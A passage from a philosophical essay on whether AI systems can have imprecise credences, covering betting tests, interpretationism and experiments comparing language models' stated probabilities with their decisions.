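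A further experiment raised the prize for Urn B to €20. For someone who values each euro equally, this multiplies the chance at which Urn A matches Urn B by 4/3. Someone who had been undecided when Urn A's chance was between 0.35 and 0.50 should now be undecided between about 0.47 and 0.67, a higher and wider range. The results largely matched these predictions.

In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) are more cautious about what the pattern means and report a new task designed to distinguish indecision from a liking for randomisation. Among the people who showed the original pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The rest fitted both explanations. About half of all participants had shown the pattern, so roughly a quarter of the total were clear cases of indecision.

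Cettolin and Riedl's experiment would also miss some imprecise credences, because it detects incomplete preferences and an imprecise credence doesn't always produce them. If a person or an AI has several probabilities for Urn B but uses worst-case maximisation, they judge the urn by the lowest one. Urn B then has a single value for them, so they should choose indifference at most once.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tried to separate imprecise beliefs from imprecise tastes in an online experiment with more than 1,300 people. Participants chose between bets on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet, for example, paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could also say that they didn't know which of two bets they preferred. Nielsen and Rigotti left those answers out when they estimated each participant's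 preferences, then used the estimate to predict a choice the participant had not faced. They paid the participant according to that prediction, which gave people a reason to say so when they didn't know which bet they preferred.

In the main sample, 39 per cent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, though this was the answer in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. The share who said so at least once was only slightly higher among those who were unsure of the probability of a verb (43 per cent) than among those who were sure of it (36 per cent). In another version, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that the chance was one third or one half, and the same share as in the main sample said at least once that they didn't know. The researchers conclude that most of the indecision came from imprecise tastes.

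This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's results, but the two experiments offered different kinds of choices. Both of Cettolin and Riedl's urns initially paid €15 or nothing, so anyone who wanted the money only had to consider which urn was more likely to pay. Nielsen and Rigotti's bets had different payoffs, so people also had to decide how much risk to take. An interpreter looking for imprecise credences in an AI should use a single prize, as Cettolin and Riedl initially did, and repeat the test with known odds, as both pairs of researchers did.

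When Nielsen and Rigotti made the bets more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who said they didn't know at least once rose from 39 to 76 per cent. In another treatment, people had to choose without the option of saying they didn't know or were indifferent. They violated transitivity (preferring a to b and b to c, but not a to c) far more often in that treatment, and indifference and incompleteness could explain about a third of the violations. About 95 per cent of participants reversed at least one strict preference between the two treatments. Many of these reversals could be mistakes, but they happened most often on the questions where other people tended to say they didn't know. An AI's inconsistent answers under forced choice might likewise be evidence about whether its credence is imprecise. The interpreter could check whether they cluster on the comparisons that the AI leaves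 open when it has the option.

### When an imprecise AI looks sharp

All of these tests can miss an imprecise credence. Suppose an AI has a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 for H but always calculates with 0.30 when it has to choose. It then behaves exactly like an AI with a sharp credence of 0.30. It accepts bets on H when r is at least 2.33 and declines them below that. It swaps 45 tickets for a point on not-H, and gives up H for a lottery once the lottery has 31 tickets. If it also always uses one function for Ellsberg's urn, it never makes the usual pair of choices.

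Levi's theory permits an AI with an imprecise credence to choose as if its credence were sharp, because E-admissibility allows it to use the same probability function every time. So no pattern of choices can exclude an imprecise credence, but some can exclude a sharp one once the interpreter knows the AI's utilities and has ruled out the rival explanations.

If an interpreter offers only one kind of bet, an AI's credence can look sharp even when the AI uses its whole credal set. Suppose the AI follows the cautious rule, and the interpreter offers it a thousand bets on H and none against H. The interpreter could then locate the AI's lower probability of 0.25 very precisely and mistake it for a sharp credence.

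The AI that calculates with 0.30 would behave differently from a sharp AI only if it switched to another function. If it used 0.30 one day and 0.50 the next, without learning anything in between, it would decline the bet at r = 2 on the first day and accept it on the second.

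## What would remain open if every choice were known

The AI accepted at r = 4 and declined at r = 2, which left an interval from 0.20 to about 0.33. If it has a sharp credence in that interval, such as 0.27, an interpreter can find it fastest by choosing each new bet so that its threshold, 1/(r + 1), falls in the middle of the remaining interval.

| r | Threshold | The AI | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
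| 2.75 | 0.267 | Accepts | 0.267 to 0.333 |
| 2.33 | 0.300 | Declines | 0.267 to 0.300 |
| 2.53 | 0.283 | Declines | 0.267 to 0.283 |
| 2.64 | 0.275 | Declines | 0.267 to 0.275 |
| 2.69 | 0.271 | Declines | 0.267 to 0.271 |

Each bet halves the interval, so five of them reduce its width from 0.133 to about 0.004. Another five would reduce it to about 0.0001.

Now suppose the AI has a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 and follows the cautious rule. Five bets on H, chosen in the same way, place its lower probability between 0.250 and 0.254. Bets against H, which win s points or lose 1, bound its upper probability. If the AI accepts at s = 4 and declines at s = 1, its upper probability is between 0.50 and 0.80, and halving that range five times narrows it to between about 0.594 and 0.603. With further bets, the estimates converge on 0.25 and 0.60. The interpreter becomes more certain about each edge,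 but the gap between them remains 0.35.

Swaps between lotteries and bets show the same gap. An AI with a sharp credence of 0.27 will give up at most 27 tickets out of 100 for a bet that pays a prize if H is true, and at most 73 for a bet that pays the same prize if H is false. For any sharp AI, the two limits add up to 100, give or take a ticket. The cautious AI's limits are 25 and 40, which add up to only 65.

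### Questions on one side only

An interpreter who offers the cautious AI only bets on H will mistake its lower probability, 0.25, for a sharp credence. One who offers only bets against H will infer a credence of 0.60, with an equally small margin of error.

Researchers can easily ask one-sided questions without meaning to. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single degree of belief can predict a language model's answers to many different questions. Some of these questions offer bets that win 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event happens and lose 1 point if it doesn't. An AI with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 and the cautious rule would decline the first bet and accept the other three, exactly as a sharp AI with a credence of 0.25 would. An even-money bet against the event would distinguish them, because only the sharp AI would accept it.

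Even a complete record of bets on both sides doesn't determine the credal set, because a wider set can go with a less cautious rule. Consider an AI with a set from 0.075 to 0.775 that scores each option by adding three-quarters of its lowest expected utility to one-quarter of its highest. It values a bet on H as a sharp AI would with a credence of

0.75 × 0.075 + 0.25 × 0.775 = 0.25,

and a bet against H as a sharp AI would with a credence of

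0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.075 = 0.60.

An AI with a set from 0.25 to 0.60 that uses worst-case maximisation gives every such bet the same score. The two AIs therefore make the same choice from any menu of options that depend only on H. Their choices about other propositions may differ. If they don't, the interpreter knows that no sharp credence fits but still can't tell how wide the AI's credal set is.

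### When there is nothing left to observe

Suppose the interpreter knows every choice the AI would make in every possible situation. David Lewis described a similar case in his 1974 essay "Radical Interpretation", which Chalmers (2025) quotes at length in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis imagines that we know all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system and must work out from them what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson, who gave radical interpretation its name, allowed his interpreter only facts about behaviour.

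Byrne points out in *Interpretivism* that Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out what he believes. Lewis's question is the one that matters if several sharp functions still fit the AI after the interpreter has learned everything about its choices.

Most AIs won't produce such a tie. If the AI has a stable switching point, more bets will locate it more precisely, and if it has a gap between 0.25 and 0.60, no sharp function fits its choices. But suppose the AI switches at 0.26 under one wording of the interpreter's offer and at 0.28 under another. Thresholds of 0.26, 0.27 and 0.28 then predict its choices equally well over an even mix of the two wordings. Repeating the offers makes this pattern clearer but doesn't break the tie.

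An interpretationist will say that the interpreter has missed nothing here. Byrne, who calls the view interpretivism, states it as the claim that someone has a belief if and only if a suitably informed, ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute it to them. He quotes Davidson's remark that what such an interpreter could know about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn". If 0.26, 0.27 and 0.28 fit equally well and none gives a simpler account, an ideal interpreter has no reason to attribute one rather than another. While some choices were unknown, the interpreter could say that one of these numbers was right and that further evidence might show which. Once every choice is known, no further evidence remains, so on this view either the credence is imprecise or there is no fact about what it is.

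This argument requires only the claim that a system has beliefs if and only if an interpreter could suitably attribute them. That claim already rules out a credence that no ideal interpreter would attribute. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes it from the stronger claim that having beliefs consists in being interpretable.

It is harder to say which of the two remaining readings follows. Taken literally, Byrne's formula makes it false that the AI's credence is 0.27, or any other number, because the ideal interpreter wouldn't attribute one. The AI therefore has no sharp credence and must be in some other state. But Byrne also asks whether an interpreter could attribute a belief to only one of two physically identical people in identical surroundings. He answers that the interpreter should say that both indeterminately have the belief. Two copies of an AI in the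 same state are duplicates of this kind, and saying that both indeterminately have a credence of 0.27 is the no-fact reading.

Schwarz, in *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, would again call the credence imprecise, since he thinks this sort of indeterminacy changes the belief state itself. That seems right when the range of credences explains what the AI does, as it does for the AI that declines to bet either for or against H. The AI that switches at 0.26 or 0.28 depending on the wording is a weaker case, because its behaviour might reflect how it reads offers more than what it thinks about H.

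### A sharp state that choices do not reveal

A realist can reject the interpretationist's premise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast interpretationism with representationalism, which holds that beliefs depend on what is "inside the head", and they quote an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of it. They also describe language agents, AI systems that combine a language model with files recording what they have observed and what they want. Suppose such an agent has a file that gives H a probability of 0.27, but the agent rounds to the nearest 0.05 before it bets. It then bets as if its credence were 0.25. On the realist's view, its credence would be a definite 0.27, though its choices would not reveal this.

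Rounding wouldn't conceal the stored figure for long if the AI also learns from evidence. The earlier test is four times as likely to come out positive if H is true as if H is false. If the AI updates the stored figure before rounding, a positive result moves 0.27 to about 0.597, which rounds to 0.60. A stored figure of 0.25 would move to about 0.571, which rounds to 0.55. So the AI's bets after the test show which figure was stored, and tests of different strengths could locate it more exactly. "Every choice" includes the choices an AI would make after learning something new, so a sharp state can stay hidden only if it makes no difference to any choice, whatever the AI learns.

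The realist can still posit such a state, but needs a reason to call it a credence, since it doesn't guide the AI's actions. Chalmers describes two kinds of theory about what gives an internal state its content. Some appeal to how the system uses the state, and often leave its content partly indeterminate. Others appeal to the information the state carries, which is roughly what it correlates with. A realist could say that an internal quantity is the AI's credence in H because it rises and falls with the evidence for H, even if it has no effect on what the AI does. But the quantity might just be a record of the evidence, with no bearing on how confident the AI is. Looking inside the AI may not settle which it is, since Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods of matching internal states to beliefs are too fragile.

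A record of choices can also fit a sharp credence when the chooser may have none. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a computer on Mars that controls a brainless human body, using a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do in each situation. Peacocke thinks the body has no beliefs, and Byrne finds that verdict debatable. An AI that looked up its answer to every bet in a table could likewise behave exactly as if it had a credence of 0.27. Interpretationists who want to deny that it has this credence can let the ideal interpreter know about the table, but then they have accepted that choices alone don't settle whether an AI has a credence.

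### How good a prediction has to be

Smolin and Wilder quote a version of interpretationism from Goldstein and Lederman (2025). On this version, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a fuller standard for explaining behaviour well, by which people have beliefs but apples don't. The hypothesis must be sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and predict behaviour accurately enough across a wide enough range of situations, including ones that never arise.

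"Sufficiently well" sets a pass mark, and more than one hypothesis can pass. Suppose an AI has a sharp credence of 0.27 and the interpreter offers it bets with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The hypothesis that its credence is 0.28 mispredicts only the bets with thresholds between 0.27 and 0.28, which are 1 per cent of the total. If the pass mark is 95 per cent, every credence from 0.22 to 0.32 passes. Read literally, the criterion then gives the AI all of these sharp credences at once, which is impossible. This tie results from the pass mark and is not evidence about whether the AI is imprecise. Byrne quotes a stricter version from Daniel Dennett, who asks for the best, most predictive interpretation, which would be 0.27 here.

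Looking for the best interpretation doesn't always single out one sharp credence. Suppose the earlier AI, with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 and the cautious rule, is offered equal numbers of bets on H and against H, with thresholds spread evenly as before. A credence of 0.40 mispredicts its choices on 15 per cent of the bets on H and 20 per cent of the bets against H, or 17.5 per cent overall. For a credence of 0.30, the figures are 5 per cent and 30 per cent, which also average 17.5. Every sharp credence from 0.25 to 0.60 does equally well, and adding more bets in the same mix won't separate them.

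The hypothesis that the AI has an imprecise credence predicts every choice correctly, though it needs one more number and a different decision rule. The tied sharp credences are only the second-best explanations. An interpreter who considered only sharp credences might conclude from the tie that there is no fact about which one the AI has. Breaking the tie by taking the midpoint, 0.425, would be worse still, because a sharp AI with that credence would accept both the bet on H at r = 2 and the even-money bet against H, and this AI declines both. Schwarz warns that when an agent takes precautions because its credences are imprecise, averaging makes those precautions look senseless.

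The tie also depends on the mix of questions. The best sharp credence is 0.25 if three-quarters of the bets are on H, and 0.60 if three-quarters are against H. In each case it predicts about 91 per cent of the choices correctly. A pass mark of 90 per cent would therefore rule out every sharp credence when the questions are balanced, but a few would pass when they are lopsided. Before an interpreter draws conclusions about the AI's beliefs from a tie, they should check whether the tie persists with a different mix of questions and whether an imprecise credence would do better.

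### Copies that do not remember

Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a "real-life task", and nobody could collect all the facts about a person. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI systems, because we can have nearly complete knowledge of their computations and can know what they would do under various conditions. An interpreter with access to a language model can save its state, make as many copies as they like, and offer each copy a different bet. No copy remembers the other offers, whereas a person who has just turned down a bet on H may get bored, try to be consistent, or wonder about the interpreter's motives.

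An interpreter who has only two of an AI's choices often has so few because they stopped asking, and they can usually ask more questions. That isn't possible if, for example, the choices come from a record of a system that nobody can run any more.

Copying raises a question about whose credence the interpreter is measuring. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and random sampling can lead two copies to reason differently about the same question. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason several times about an uncertain claim, such as whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. They then made copies that shared the same piece of reasoning and asked each copy for a probability. They collected 750 answers from each model in each of three subject areas, with 30 cases per area. About half of the variation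 in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the copy started with.

Copies that had reasoned separately still had much in common, and answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions that followed another. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the answers and decisions followed the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to an individual instance (the model together with the text it has produced so far) as well as to the model.

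Answers from fresh copies of the AI may therefore mix several credences. Suppose that, after reasoning about H, half the copies reach a sharp credence of 0.25 and half reach 0.60. The copies at 0.60 will accept only the bet on H at r = 2, and those at 0.25 will accept only the even-money bet against H. An interpreter who makes each offer once, to a different copy, has a 25 per cent chance of seeing both declined, which would look like an imprecise credence. Repeating the offers many times would distinguish the two cases, because the AI with the credal set and the cautious rule declines both every time. The interpreter could also let one copy reason about H, then make two copies of it and offer one bet to each. If the new copies kept the credence it had reached, at least one of them would accept.

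### Questions that create a credence

Asking again without memory doesn't help if the AI had no credence in H until someone asked. A person who has never considered whether 7 × 83 is more than 500 can work out that it is, but that doesn't mean they believed it all along. Similarly, an AI may be disposed to reach some credence in H when it considers the matter, even if it has none beforehand. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a neural network would store in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are active at a particular time. An AI's answer to a bet reveals an occurrent state, which the offer may have helped to produce. Smolin and Wilder accept that when people turn fuzzy beliefs into exact numbers or actions, the method of questioning can likewise influence their answers.

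The argument that bets on H and against H converge on the two edges of a credal set faces a serious problem if the offer itself can change the AI's credence. Suppose that when someone invites the AI to bet on H, it looks for reasons to doubt H and arrives at a sharp credence of 0.25. When someone invites it to bet against H, it looks for reasons to believe H and arrives at 0.60. It will then make all the same bets as an AI that has a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 and follows the cautious rule, and its ticket limits will also add up to 65. Resetting the AI between offers would make the problem worse, because an AI that remembered its earlier reasoning might notice that it had considered only one side.

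The interpreter can test whether the offers are causing the gap by having the AI think about H before mentioning any bets, then offering different bets to copies that share that reasoning. If the gap disappears, the offers were probably causing it. If it remains and the copies answer without further reasoning, an imprecise credence becomes a better explanation.

Thinking about H first might lead an undecided AI to settle on a number, so the test could create the sharp credence it was meant to detect. Smolin and Wilder avoided part of this problem by not asking for a number in the first step, so that the shared reasoning would influence the later answers without settling them. An interpreter could do the same and compare copies that reasoned first with copies that didn't.

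A realist can say that the AI had a sharp credence before the question and that the question disturbed it, as a cold thermometer slightly cools the water it measures. This view would be reasonable if a short question, a long discussion and a bet all led the AI to values close to 0.27. If they led it to 0.22, 0.27 and 0.35, the realist could still insist that the AI had one true value beforehand. An interpretationist would say that the AI was equally disposed to reach each of the three values, and that there is no reason to say it had already reached any of them.

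## What experiments on language models show

In a large-scale study of nine language models, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number for each uncertain event could account for a model's answers to different questions about that event.

### One number for sixteen answers

The models ranged from the small, weak Gemma 3 4B to the much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three subject areas. In the medical cases, it read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the social science cases, it read about an experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

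Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model said how probable the event was, using a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In one, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 added terms to the decision: four were bets on the event, four were rules such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%", and four specified how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. The terms matched across these three framings, so a sharp AI would treat them alike. For example, it should act when its credence is at least 0.20 if the bet wins 4 points or loses 1, if the rule sets a 20% threshold, or if missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test.

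Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. In their statistical model, the stated probability equals z on average, and the chance of acting depends on z through

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z,

where the log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes acting more likely. Together, α and β fix a threshold at which the language model acts half the time, and β determines how abruptly it switches there. Suppose the threshold is 1/3. With β = 5, the language model acts 81 per cent of the time when z is 0.40 and 12 per cent of the time when z is 0.25. With β = 1, the figures are 57 and 40 per cent, so knowing z would be little help in predicting what it does.

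The researchers estimated α and β from one group of cases and made predictions about another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They measured success partly by the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (0.5 for guessing). For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of acting still rose with z, but weakly and noisily, while the strongest models came close to switching at a single threshold.

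For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder's equation also predicted answers in a framing or subject area they had left out when fitting it, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is better evidence than a good fit to answers already used, because a flexible statistical model can find patterns in almost any set of answers. It suggests that the strongest models apply much the same rule to bets, thresholds and costs.

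For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The researchers calculated this share by comparing how far each prediction beat chance, which is a concordance of 0.50. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 92 per cent. An interpreter can therefore predict one of these models almost as well by asking it for a probability as by using all its other answers.

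### Looking for a second number

An imprecise credence in H needs at least two numbers, a lower and an upper probability. Smolin and Wilder tested whether two hidden numbers per case would predict the answers better than one. They predicted each answer from the other 15 and found no detectable improvement in any of the 27 combinations of model and subject area. The result looks like evidence against imprecise credences, though Smolin and Wilder had not set out to test for them.

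If a second hidden number doesn't improve predictions of an AI's choices, that is weaker evidence of a sharp credence than it seems. Suppose an AI's credal set always extends 0.1 on either side of its midpoint, so that a midpoint of 0.40 goes with a set from 0.30 to 0.50. Anyone who knows the midpoint can work out both ends and predict every choice, including bets against the event. A second number would then add nothing, even though the AI's credence is never sharp. The same is true whenever the midpoint determines the width, for example if sets are widest in the middle and narrow towards 0 and 1. The test can detect imprecision only if sets with the same midpoint can have different widths.

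The Werewolf cases were probably the best place to look for variation in the width of a model's credence. In one example, the model plays the first day of a game against six others, two of whom are werewolves. Before anyone has spoken, the chance that a given one of them is a werewolf is exactly 1/3. A model might also arrive at 1/3 much later in a game, after hearing several accusations from people who may be lying. If conflicting evidence makes a model's credence imprecise, the width should differ between these two cases. The patients' profiles all contain much the same list of facts, so the width is less likely to vary among them.

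Even if the widths varied, the prompts would have hidden much of the variation. Every bet was on the event, so under the cautious rule the bets depend only on the lower probability. If the AI is equally cautious about the other decisions, the lower probability determines all 13 of them. The upper probability could then affect only the three probability answers, so adding a second hidden number would help little.

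The thresholds provide a stronger argument for sharpness. Suppose the AI whose set extends 0.1 on either side of its midpoint states that midpoint when asked for a probability. At r = 2, the cautious rule makes it accept a bet only when its lower probability is at least 1/3, so its midpoint must be at least 0.43. The cost framing can lower the threshold instead. If missing the disease costs 2 and a needless test costs 1, an AI with a set of the same width that minimizes its worst expected cost will screen the patient once its midpoint reaches 0.30. (Its set is then 0.20 to 0.40, and screening and not screening both have a worst expected cost of 0.80.) A sharp AI would switch at 1/3 in both framings.

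Weaker models often had higher thresholds for bets. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this, and so could misunderstanding the odds. The strongest models showed little difference between framings, and GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were the closest to the ones in its instructions. These results count against the idea that these models combine a wide credal set with a rule that guards against the worst case, but not against an imprecise AI that picks one number from its set, states it and uses it for everything.

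The prompts may also have encouraged models to pick one number. Each asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could write an estimate such as "about 30 per cent" and compare it with the threshold. None allowed a model to answer that it had no view. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which one of the 16 answers didn't fit the required format, which would exclude cases where a model didn't choose. This can't have mattered much for the GPT-5.6 models, since at least 99 per cent of their cases were kept, but only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases were kept for Llama 3.1 70B.

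### Why the same model gives different answers

When copies of a model reason separately about a case, they often reach different probabilities. In the experiment with copies described earlier, Smolin and Wilder used five pieces of reasoning per case and collected five answers after each. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. That proportion doesn't show how far apart the answers were. It would be a half if the reasoning shifted the answer by 0.05 either way and copies with the same reasoning also differed by about 0.05, but it would also be a half if both figures were 0.005.

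One explanation is that every copy has the same sharp credence, say 0.27, and that the final step of producing an answer adds some randomness. Copies that share their reasoning should then be no more alike than copies that don't, but Smolin and Wilder found that they are more alike. The reasoning might be noisy too, with each piece an imperfect attempt to retrieve the same 0.27. But decisions also tend to follow the value that the reasoning reached. If one copy reasons its way to 0.40 and bets accordingly, while another reaches 0.15 and declines, neither is acting on 0.27. That number might still be useful as an average over many copies, but then it resembles a statistic about the copies more than a belief that any of them has.

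Alternatively, each copy might have its own sharp credence once it has reasoned. This would be unsurprising, since two doctors with the same training can disagree after thinking about the same patient. It fits the experiment well but leaves half of the variation unexplained. The prompt for a probability asks for reasoning first, so copies that start from the same text write different things before they answer. Some of the remaining variation may therefore come from further changes in credence. If so, a copy's credence is sharp only at a particular point in its text, and the interpreter has to say which point matters.

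The third possibility is that the model has one imprecise state and different runs draw different numbers from it, as Levi's theory allows. The table compares the explanations using the two swaps described earlier, 45 lottery tickets for a bet on H and 45 tickets for a bet against H. Any sharp AI should make at least one of these swaps. The comparison assumes that random mistakes are uncommon.

| Explanation | Does shared reasoning make answers more alike? | Both swaps refused after the same reasoning | Both swaps refused after different reasoning |
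|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp credence, with noise in the final answer | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| A different sharp credence in each copy | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| One wide credal set and the cautious rule | Possibly | Usually | Usually |
| One wide credal set, with one function chosen per piece of reasoning | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |

The second and fourth rows are the same. If the reasoning always settles which function a copy will use, we can't use the copies' later answers to tell a model with an imprecise credence from a collection of copies with different sharp credences. Smolin and Wilder's findings rule out the first row as a complete account, but they don't show which of the others is correct, because Smolin and Wilder offered no bets against the event.

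Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used a method that can separate the spread within one answer from the spread between runs. The models read a description of a scene and gave the probability of a claim about it, before and after reading one more sentence. In one format, each answer contained five candidate probabilities, with weights that added up to 1. For one of the models, Gemma 31B, the candidates were 13.3 per cent closer together after a sentence introduced as something "you learned" and 7.6 per cent further apart after the same kind of sentence introduced with "Someone said that". The prompt asked for five candidates, so even a model with a sharp credence would have had to supply a spread. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model has a credal set that shrinks when the evidence is firm and grows when it is hearsay. The weights fit the black-box reading better, because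 the members of a credal set aren't weighted by how likely they are to be correct.

### The model, the instance and the persona

The right description of this variation depends partly on who has the belief. If ten committee members each have a different sharp credence in H, it would be odd to treat the range of their credences as one member's imprecise credence. If the believer is an instance of the model, differences between instances are like differences between committee members. But if the believer is the model itself, the range across instances is a candidate for its credal set.

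Smolin and Wilder's results give some support to both views, since an instance's answers helped to predict other instances' decisions but usually predicted its own better. An interpretationist can attribute a rough credence to the model and a more exact one to the instance, just as we might say both that economists expect a recession and that a particular economist gives it a 70 per cent chance.

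*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives another reason to take instances seriously. The probabilities that models gave in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1 and that two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Within a single conversation, stronger models mostly obeyed these rules. If obeying them is a mark of having credences, the instance qualifies better than the model does. However, an instance can read its earlier answers and make later ones match, which may explain part of its coherence.

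*From Drift to Coherence* reports an experiment in which a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one conversation. The probabilities of its next answer drifted in the early rounds, although it received no new information. An interpreter who asks one instance for 20 bets may therefore change the credence while measuring it. Putting each question to a separate copy avoids this.

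A third possibility is that the believer is the model in a particular persona. Smolin and Wilder mention this possibility but did not test it. Researchers could adapt their method by having the model answer as a cautious doctor in some conversations and as a professional gambler in others, then checking whether each persona's answers predict the other's decisions as well as its own. However, personas can also differ in their desires. A gambler who enjoys risk may accept a bet that an equally confident doctor declines. Choices with a single prize would avoid this problem.

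### Reports that leave something out

The studies so far treat a stated probability as one answer among others. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could be the credence that guides a model's decisions. They gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout 200 patient cases in each of four medical tasks, with five repetitions. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition as present or absent, or deferred.

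If the stated number is the model's credence, two conditions should hold. First, once we know the number, the model's action should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. Among patients to whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of illness, those it diagnoses as ill should be no more likely to be ill than those it doesn't. If they are more likely, the model was acting on information that the stated number left out. Second, as the number rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Neither condition requires the interpreter to know how much weight the model gives to each kind of mistake. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the data fit some nearly rational agent whose credence is the stated number.

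All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though often not by much. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15 per cent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. The results on the second condition were better. The model shifted clearly in the right direction in nine combinations, and the results were consistent with no shift in six. Only Llama on the fever task shifted the wrong way.

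Imprecise credences could explain the failures. Suppose a model states 0.30 for two patients, but its credal set runs from 0.25 to 0.35 for one and from 0.05 to 0.55 for the other. Its actions may then depend on the width of the set, which the stated number leaves out. But noise in the model's reports would produce the same failures. Perhaps the model has a sharp credence of 0.25 for one patient and 0.35 for the other, but states 0.30 for both. If it acts on its actual credences, its actions will help distinguish the patients. The reports and the actions also came from separate conversations, so two instances may have reached different conclusions.

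Smolin and Wilder ran a related check that supports the more ordinary explanations. They inferred z from all 16 answers rather than from one stated probability, which should average out much of the noise. For the most capable models, the decisions then contained little information about the outcome beyond z (less than 5 per cent on their measure). The two studies used different models and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of what a single report leaves out is probably noise rather than the second number that an imprecise credence would need.

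Giving the model an option to defer is a more promising way to find imprecise credences. Suppose a wrong diagnosis loses 1 point and deferring loses 0.3. A model with a sharp credence of 0.25 that the patient is ill would diagnose the patient as healthy, with an expected loss of 0.25. A model with a credal set from 0.10 to 0.40 that guards against the worst case would defer, because the highest credence in its set gives the same diagnosis an expected loss of 0.40. If a model states 0.25 for two groups of patients but defers more often for the group with conflicting evidence, a sharp credence does not easily explain the difference, unless the model expects deferral to lead to further tests, which are more useful when the present evidence is shaky. Telling the model that nobody will learn anything more before the patient's treatment begins would help rule out that explanation.

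### Bets that go against stated confidence

The gap between reports and actions can be much larger than in the medical tasks. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, forecasting questions from the website Metaculus. Each model first gave its confidence that an event would happen. Later it saw a market price for the event and could bet up to a fixed sum on either side. The direction of the bets matched the models' confidence at most 79 per cent of the time in any condition, and the GPT models bet the wrong way in a majority of cases.

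Learning from the market price can't explain these reversals. A model that starts at 0.70 and is shown a price of 0.50 might reasonably move to 0.60, but it should still bet that the event will happen. Most of the models could work out a bet, since all except Gemma chose the right side when the event was a fair coin toss. Some may have bet on the outcome they rated more likely instead of the underpriced side. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.70 when the price is 0.90 should bet against it, but could easily bet for it by mistake.

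The bets were quite stable. Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their money in one condition and the logarithm of their money in another, and the directions of the bets had a correlation of around 90 per cent between the two. So something consistent other than the models' reported confidence was guiding the bets. An interpreter who relies on choices could still attribute a credence to these models, but it would differ from what they say. The models are also older than most of those in Smolin and Wilder's study, where the strongest models' words and decisions agreed much better.

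This set-up comes closer than Smolin and Wilder's to a test for imprecision, because the models could take either side. With a price of 0.40, a sharp AI that values money linearly should bet everything on the event if its credence is above 0.40 and everything against it if its credence is below. An AI that has a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 and follows the cautious rule should bet nothing. It would therefore be informative to know how often a model stakes nothing, and whether it does so over a range of prices around its stated confidence. The interpreter would still need to rule out a general reluctance to bet, for example by offering bets on coin tosses at the same prices.

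### Updating and local patterns

Rules for learning from evidence could also help identify a credence, but only if the model follows them. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of having language models take in evidence. Some produced nearly exact Bayesian updates. Others looked more like a learned rule of thumb, and these often led to better performance on the task that followed. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' probabilities don't match the world, so that calculating correctly from them doesn't help.

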